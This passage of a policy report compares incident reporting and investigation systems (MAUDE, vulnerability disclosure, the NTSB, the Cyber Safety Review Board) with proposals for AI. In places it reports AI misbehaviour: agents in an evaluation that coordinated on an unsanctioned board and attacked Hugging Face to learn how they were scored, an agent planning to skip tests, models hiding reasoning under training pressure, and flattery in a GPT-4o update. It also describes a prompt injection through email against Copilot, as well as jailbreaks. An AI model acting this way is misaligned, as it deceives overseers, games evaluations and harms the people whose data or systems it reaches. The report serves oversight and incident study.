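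The FDA nevertheless kept allowing summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, according to a BMJ study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had wrongly entered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. That is a small number beside two million reports a year, and the vagueness of the reports seems worse. Of the reports, 57% described an event "without identified device or use problem", from which an engineer at another company can learn very little.

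The FDA is merging seven databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run, into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency's announcement scheduled MAUDE's replacement for May 2026, but the change appears to have been delayed. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note from that month, still said device data would be added in the near future, and The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) drew on MAUDE in August. The duty to report has not changed. A single database should make reports easier to find, but fields left blank in those reports will still be blank.

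### Why report counts are not rates

Even complete and punctual reports would not show which product is safer. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to calculate event rates or compare devices, because nobody knows how often people use each device or what share of events they report.

| | Meter A | Meter B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 50 |
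| Uses | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reports per million uses | 20 | 50 |
| Share of events reported | 10% | 50% |
| True number of events | 2,000 | 100 |
| True events per 10,000 uses | 2 | 1 |

Meter A has 200 reports and meter B has 50, but B has two and a half times as many reports per use. A's users report only a tenth of their events, while B's users report half, so A fails twice as often, at 2 events per 10,000 uses compared with 1 for B. If B's users also reported only a tenth, its 50 reports would represent 500 events, or 5 per 10,000 uses, and B would fail more often than A.

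A regulator that punished companies for high report counts would therefore punish the ones that report diligently. AI developers usually log how often people use a hosted model, so they could supply the usage data that MAUDE lacks. The share of incidents that get reported would still be unknown.

### AI devices in MAUDE

Reports from actual use are very important for medical AI because the evidence gathered before sale is limited. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only three of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had been tested in studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

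MAUDE contains little information about AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a glucose meter with an app, accounted for 594 of them. The reports were also less complete than usual. In 73%, information was missing on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general, and none included the location of the event.

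The event types were also misleading. Both reports classed as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and according to both reports the device was not to blame. One "injury" followed a false negative from a heart analysis, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues summarise a study of reports from 2015 to 2021, in which Correia and colleagues found that user errors were especially likely to cause harm. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

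Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for reports on 903 AI devices and found some for only 52. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 29 of those 43 had no matching report in MAUDE. Matching reports by product name may have missed some, and a company can find a fault itself before anyone reports it. Still, a regulator watching only MAUDE would have had no warning about most of these recalls.

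MAUDE's categories capture some of an algorithm's errors but not others. A wrong result for one patient fits well enough, because there are codes for incorrect readings and for software problems. But the codes leave gaps. Between late April and late August 2026, reporters chose "Computer Software Problem" 11,850 times and "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times across all devices, according to openFDA, the FDA's public data service.

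A reporting system built on individual cases cannot detect errors that appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with software that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated. Such a reporting system also cannot detect that software has become less accurate because a hospital uses it on a different population, or that it makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than another.

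They propose that manufacturers file quarterly updates on changes to training data and conditions of use, along with checks for unstable or unequal performance. This would be closer to continuous monitoring than to incident reporting, and it also suits general-purpose AI. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice in one language will produce few cases that anyone would think to report.

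### From finder to fix

Vulnerability disclosure usually starts with someone outside the company that makes the software. Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's booking software lets any logged-in patient read other patients' files. The researcher privately tells the software's maker which version is affected and how to reproduce the problem. If the maker does not answer, or if several companies use the same faulty code, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies and keeps them to a common schedule.

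The maker, or another authorised organisation, assigns the weakness a CVE number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem. The maker then writes, tests and releases a fix. Publication of the weakness normally follows, so that clinics know why they should install the fix.

The deadline for public disclosure puts pressure on software vendors to fix vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not it has been fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix and, if one arrives in time, another 30 for users to install it. An injured patient has no similar leverage over a device manufacturer.

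Researchers take a legal risk, because the methods they use to find a weakness can look like hacking. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. These protections are incomplete, because a company can waive only its own claims and the department's policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

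### Adapting disclosure to AI

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose extending coordinated disclosure from security weaknesses to flaws in general, including bias and unreliable output. Deciding what counts as a flaw is difficult because a model has no specification that lists every correct answer. They would therefore expand the model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limits, so that researchers can test the model against its developer's claims. An independent panel would settle disputes between researchers and developers.

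*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on the people who send the reports. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, safe harbours for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared way to send a report to every company it may concern. Safe harbours matter because many AI companies' terms of use forbid the kind of testing that finds flaws. The Justice Department's policy covers only security research, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may fall outside it. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators in their report for California.

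Adoption has been piecemeal. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, in a trial of flaw disclosure. A panel from the institute judged their reports against the model's documentation, revised the documentation where warranted, and paid for successful submissions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders for jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Those programmes are much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues propose, because the company chooses in advance which flaws it wants to hear about.

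### Flaws without a patch

The booking software exposes patients' files every time someone follows the researcher's steps, but a language model given the same prompt may behave differently each time. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 200 attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. But across a million such prompts, the model would give the instructions about 5,000 times. One demonstration is often enough for a software report, but a useful AI flaw report needs to include the failure rate and the number of attempts used to measure it.

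It is also less clear when a flaw in an AI model has been fixed. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded prompt may still get through, and a stricter filter will refuse more harmless requests. This makes it hard to define what the company must finish by day 90. If the weights are public, the developer also cannot correct copies people have already downloaded.

The original vulnerability reporting system still works well for faults in the software around a model. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. They reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, it received a CVE number, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before publication. Treating all AI flaws as a new category would mean abandoning a process that already handles some of them.

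Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so telling one developer is not enough. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, and vulnerability coordinators are used to handling it. But with AI, it may be unclear which models are affected until someone tests each one. The companies that build products on those models also need to know, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

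Publication is the hardest part of software vulnerability reporting to apply to AI. Describing a software weakness helps attackers, but users can protect themselves by installing the fix. If a jailbreak has no reliable fix, publishing the prompt mainly gives attackers a working tool. One compromise would be to publish the type of flaw, the models affected and the failure rate, and to share the prompt itself only with developers and trusted testers. Outsiders would then have to rely on those testers to check a company's claim that it has solved the problem, which would weaken the pressure that makes disclosure deadlines effective.

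### More reports than maintainers can handle

AI is meanwhile straining the original system for reporting software vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to fix vulnerabilities in important open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. AI models can now scan a major project and find vulnerabilities in minutes. Maintainers have been receiving duplicate reports from organisations working separately, sometimes with conflicting fixes.

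The head of Endor Labs, one of the founding members, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed weaknesses found in recent months had a fix. Endor Labs sells security products and benefits if the problem looks urgent, and recent discoveries are the least likely to have a fix yet. But even if the true share were several times higher, most would still lack one.

A 90-day disclosure deadline puts reasonable pressure on a company with a security team and one serious report. But a volunteer with hundreds of reports will miss it, and publication will then expose users who have no fix to install. Delaying publication is also riskier than it used to be, because an attacker with a similar AI model may find the same weakness independently.

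Akrites offers maintainers one response team and one confidential disclosure process, and will itself write fixes for critical software that no longer has a maintainer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are founding members, but none of them had joined the alliance behind SAFE when it published its draft in August. One possible reason is that Akrites deals mostly with faults in other people's software, while SAFE would have the companies report their own agents' misconduct.

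Anyone running a reporting scheme for AI flaws should expect the same flood of reports, since researchers can use models to search for flaws in other models. Sorting reports, merging duplicates and testing fixes will probably cost far more than collecting the reports.

### What breach notification achieved

Neither MAUDE nor vulnerability disclosure comes with a good estimate of how much harm it prevents. The best evidence is from a related rule, the US state laws that make companies disclose data breaches. States passed these laws at different times and on different terms, which lets researchers compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The 10.1% fall in complaints that Wei and Heim cite comes from a similar comparison, which Kesari published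 in 2023 as *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but they probably understate the reduction. People who learn that a company has lost their data are more likely to check their accounts and complain, so notification by itself should increase complaints. The reduction is still modest, and it comes from data breaches, where the harm is familiar and a company can often count the people affected. In AI incidents, the harm and the number of people affected are seldom as clear.

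Kesari also found that breach notification laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by about 4%. Part of that rise may come from extra notices prompting extra complaints, but it is still a reason for AI laws to exclude trivial incidents. Someone then has to decide which incidents are trivial. For data breaches, many states let the company judge whether harm is likely, although it has the most to lose from disclosure. AI developers have similar discretion under California's SB 53, which requires them to report a model's deception only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is usually the first to make that judgment and often the only one with the logs needed to check it.

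## Independent investigation: the NTSB model

An AI developer that holds the only logs of an incident can largely decide what everyone else learns about it. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA could do the same after a crash if they investigated themselves, since they hold most of the evidence and may share the blame. In the United States, an outside agency, the NTSB, investigates instead. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it independent in 1974 and authorised it to evaluate other safety agencies.

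### From the crash site to the recommendations

Investigators start with evidence that may not last. They secure the wreckage and flight recorders, interview witnesses, and collect maintenance records and radar data. The NTSB can subpoena evidence that a company refuses to hand over.

The NTSB can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it relies on a party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and others with relevant technical knowledge to join the investigation, and the FAA takes part by right. The parties send engineers and pilots, but may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties' staff help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, while the NTSB's own staff write the analysis.

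The board, which has five seats, then votes in public on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. A "probable cause" can include several failures by several organisations. The recommendations are not binding. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any it receives, but it can reject them.

Federal law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They can use the investigators' factual reports and question investigators about what they observed, but not about their opinion of the cause. A family suing an airline can therefore draw on the NTSB's facts but needs its own experts to prove fault.

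Most countries separate investigation from liability in a similar way. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue both in separate proceedings. The no-blame rule also allows investigators to name whoever failed, and the NTSB often does so bluntly.

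This capacity is expensive. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees in September 2025 and receives $145 million a year, about three quarters of which goes on pay. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, or roughly $110,000 each, though a major crash costs far more to investigate than a light aircraft's bad landing. Croxton and colleagues' reporting hub for AI would cost less than a fifth as much as the NTSB, even at the top of their estimate. An agency investigating AI incidents would have fewer cases than the NTSB, but it would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as frontier developers.

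### Manufacturers inside the inquiry

The main criticism of the party system is that companies help investigate accidents for which they may later have to pay. The best-known example is TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank. Boeing had studied the heating of that tank on a military version of the 747 in 1980, but the NTSB did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing said its staff working with investigators had not known about the study because a different division had done it. Even if that is true, the investigators had depended on Boeing to search its own files.

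RAND, a research institute, assessed the party system for the NTSB in *Safety in the Skies* (2000). It found that the parties' exposure to lawsuits created an inherent conflict of interest and that the NTSB's staff were overstretched. RAND still advised keeping the system, and recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

The NTSB can also discipline parties to an investigation. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a panel that blew off a 737 in flight, after a Boeing executive discussed the case with journalists. An investigator of AI incidents would find that sanction harder to use. Thousands of engineers outside Boeing understand aircraft structures, but few people outside a frontier developer know how it trained a particular model. Excluding the developer would therefore hurt the investigation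 too.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the analysis from the board's final report.

The helicopter crew missed parts of two radio calls, which contributed to the collision. A controller told them that the jet was circling to a different runway, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. Investigators know this because they could compare what the controller transmitted with what the helicopter's voice recorder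 picked up.

The danger was on record for years before the crash, in several databases that measured it differently.

| Source | Period | Events near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |
| Radar records of helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
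| Cockpit instructions to avoid a collision, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Automated detection of airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

The last row is the source of the NTSB's March 2025 figure of 15,214 "close-proximity events". In 85 of those events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). The number of pilots' reports is also 85, but this is a coincidence. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions of a close call.

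Pilots had also described close calls to ASRS, so confidential reporting had worked, but the FAA failed to use the information it had. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, without success. When they asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts instead, it refused, saying the term applies to movement on the ground.

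Other organisations also missed the pattern. Pilots in the Army brigade involved had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft were triggering collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

The investigation met resistance. An FAA safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had requested, even after agreeing to, so subpoena power evidently does not guarantee that investigators get everything they ask for.

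### Fifty recommendations

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board also named errors by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army as causes. In January 2026 it made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

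The NTSB had already issued two urgent recommendations in March 2025, to close part of the helicopter route when certain runways were in use and to find an alternative route. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

Progress on the 50 recommendations has been much slower. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained in July that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unacceptable in September. The FAA had not necessarily carried out the recommendations behind the other 22, because the NTSB can accept a plan. By then the FAA had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities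 and issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

The biggest dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a possible collision. Homendy told Reuters that it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. After a 2019 collision in Alaska, the NTSB had recommended it for air tour operators in busy areas. The FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the Washington crash, that existing requirements were adequate.

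The Senate then passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed a rival bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026. Homendy and Graham (2026) had told the rival bill's sponsors in February that the NTSB could not support the version they introduced, partly because it did not fully require ADS-B In. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal on the ROTOR Act that would make ADS-B In mandatory by 2031, six years after the crash (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*). In November, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still warning of safety risks at the airport (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

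So the collision happened despite plentiful data, and the main recommendation of a thorough investigation was not adopted quickly, even though conditions for adoption were unusually favourable. The collision had killed 67 people near the Capitol, and organised families were lobbying Congress. Less prominent recommendations can wait longer. The NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations in September 2025, and over the previous year it had issued 138 new ones and closed 79 as acceptably resolved.

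The investigation still gave Congress a specific list of recommendations, and a public "unacceptable" rating makes the FAA's refusals harder to hide. The delay would be a bigger problem for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model several times before a five-year deadline arrives. Lawmakers could at least require developers to respond publicly to each recommendation within weeks.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

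The US government has already tried to copy the NTSB in cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The board sat in the Department of Homeland Security and drew its members from federal agencies and private companies. It had no subpoena power and could not order fixes.

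The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews: one on a weakness in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software; one on the hacking group Lapsus$; and one on a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email through Microsoft's servers. The Microsoft review shows that outside investigators can find errors in a company's explanation of an incident. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a key to its systems. The board established that Microsoft did not know how they obtained it, and Microsoft corrected its account. The board also called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could reach these findings only because Microsoft cooperated.

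Board members' jobs created ongoing conflicts of interest. The deputy chair worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft, and other members came from firms that sell security products. Members with a conflict had to step aside from a review, but that did not settle who would decide whether to investigate their companies. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although Biden's order had made that its first task.

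In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US phone companies, and never published a report on the intrusion. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. The NTSB's legal basis is stronger, though President Trump removed its vice chair that May.

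Congress may now try again. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the proposal in November. The bill's backers also propose safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

A statute would make a new board harder to dismiss than the old one. Subpoena power would matter even more, because the developer may hold every relevant record. The trigger for an investigation is also important, because a board that could act only after serious harm would overlook near misses, as most AI reporting laws do.

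### Evidence without wreckage

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that someone investigating an incident would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They adapt methods that aviation and other fields use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes, and they sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had at the time of the incident. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understood the situation, made decisions or acted.

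Take the agent from earlier that deletes a company's live customer records. Several explanations would fit the same outcome, and each needs different evidence:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's standing instructions told the agent to clear out old data | System | The exact instructions in force that day |
| The software around the model cut off an error message | System | The software's code and the full, uncut output |
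| A web page contained hidden instructions from an attacker | Contextual | Everything the agent read, including the page as it then was |
| The agent had permissions it did not need | Contextual | A list of its tools and access rights |
| The agent mistook the live database for a test copy | Cognitive | Its written reasoning and the commands it issued |

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the nearest equivalent to a cockpit voice recording. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to skip tests. But they also cite evidence that models penalised for such thoughts during training can learn to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore need to know how the developer trained the model to judge how far to trust its written reasoning.

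AI investigators could have an advantage over the NTSB, which had to simulate the Washington collision to find out whether newer warning systems would have helped. With the same model, instructions and tools, an AI investigator could rerun the incident itself hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. This would give a failure rate instead of a single reconstruction. Rerunning an incident works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, and a website or server the agent used may have changed since the incident.

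Even with full access, investigators may not be able to determine the cause of an incident. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

Databases built from news reports contain almost none of this evidence. A journalist can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but seldom which version gave it or what instructions it had. Ezell and colleagues note that developers rarely volunteer sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Richards and colleagues (2025) accept in *From Incidents to Insights* that reliance on the media keeps the AI Incident Database from achieving its original aim of learning from technical failures. They find the database more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to incidents.

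### METR and the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of independent investigation. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

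Hugging Face could have detected an intrusion from its own records, but it could hardly have seen the agents' earlier discussions. Those findings matter for prevention because, if agents attack to find out how they will be graded, a developer needs to examine its training and test design as well as its network security.

The finding about motive is also the least certain, and METR worded it cautiously. Investigators can count agents on a message board fairly easily, but to infer why the agents acted, they have to interpret written reasoning that may be incomplete or misleading. Ideally, they would also rerun the test with the scoring rules disclosed to see whether the agents still attacked.

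METR was much faster than the NTSB, which took a year to investigate the Washington collision. But METR has no subpoena power, so an investigation of this kind can go only as far as the developer permits. An outside evaluator may also want the developer's cooperation on its next project. A public investigator with legal powers would avoid that dependence and could require a developer to preserve records before anyone knew which ones mattered.

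### Who may use the findings

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate the investigation of AI incidents from liability, as aviation does. Under the AI Act, the authorities that receive reports of serious incidents also enforce the law, so engineers have little reason to be frank with them.

The objection to this separation is that victims and regulators need the same facts as investigators. After a plane crash, families can hire their own experts to examine wreckage and radar data. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have only the agent's output, while the developer holds the rest of the evidence. If investigators obtained the developer's logs but had to keep them secret, the separation would mostly protect the developer.

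A compromise modelled on the American rule for NTSB reports would let courts and regulators use the factual record but not the investigators' analysis. Staff interviews could have stronger protection, to encourage candour. However, this would reassure AI developers less than it reassures airlines, because the most damaging evidence against a developer is likely to be in the logs and the agent's own reasoning, which would be part of the factual record.
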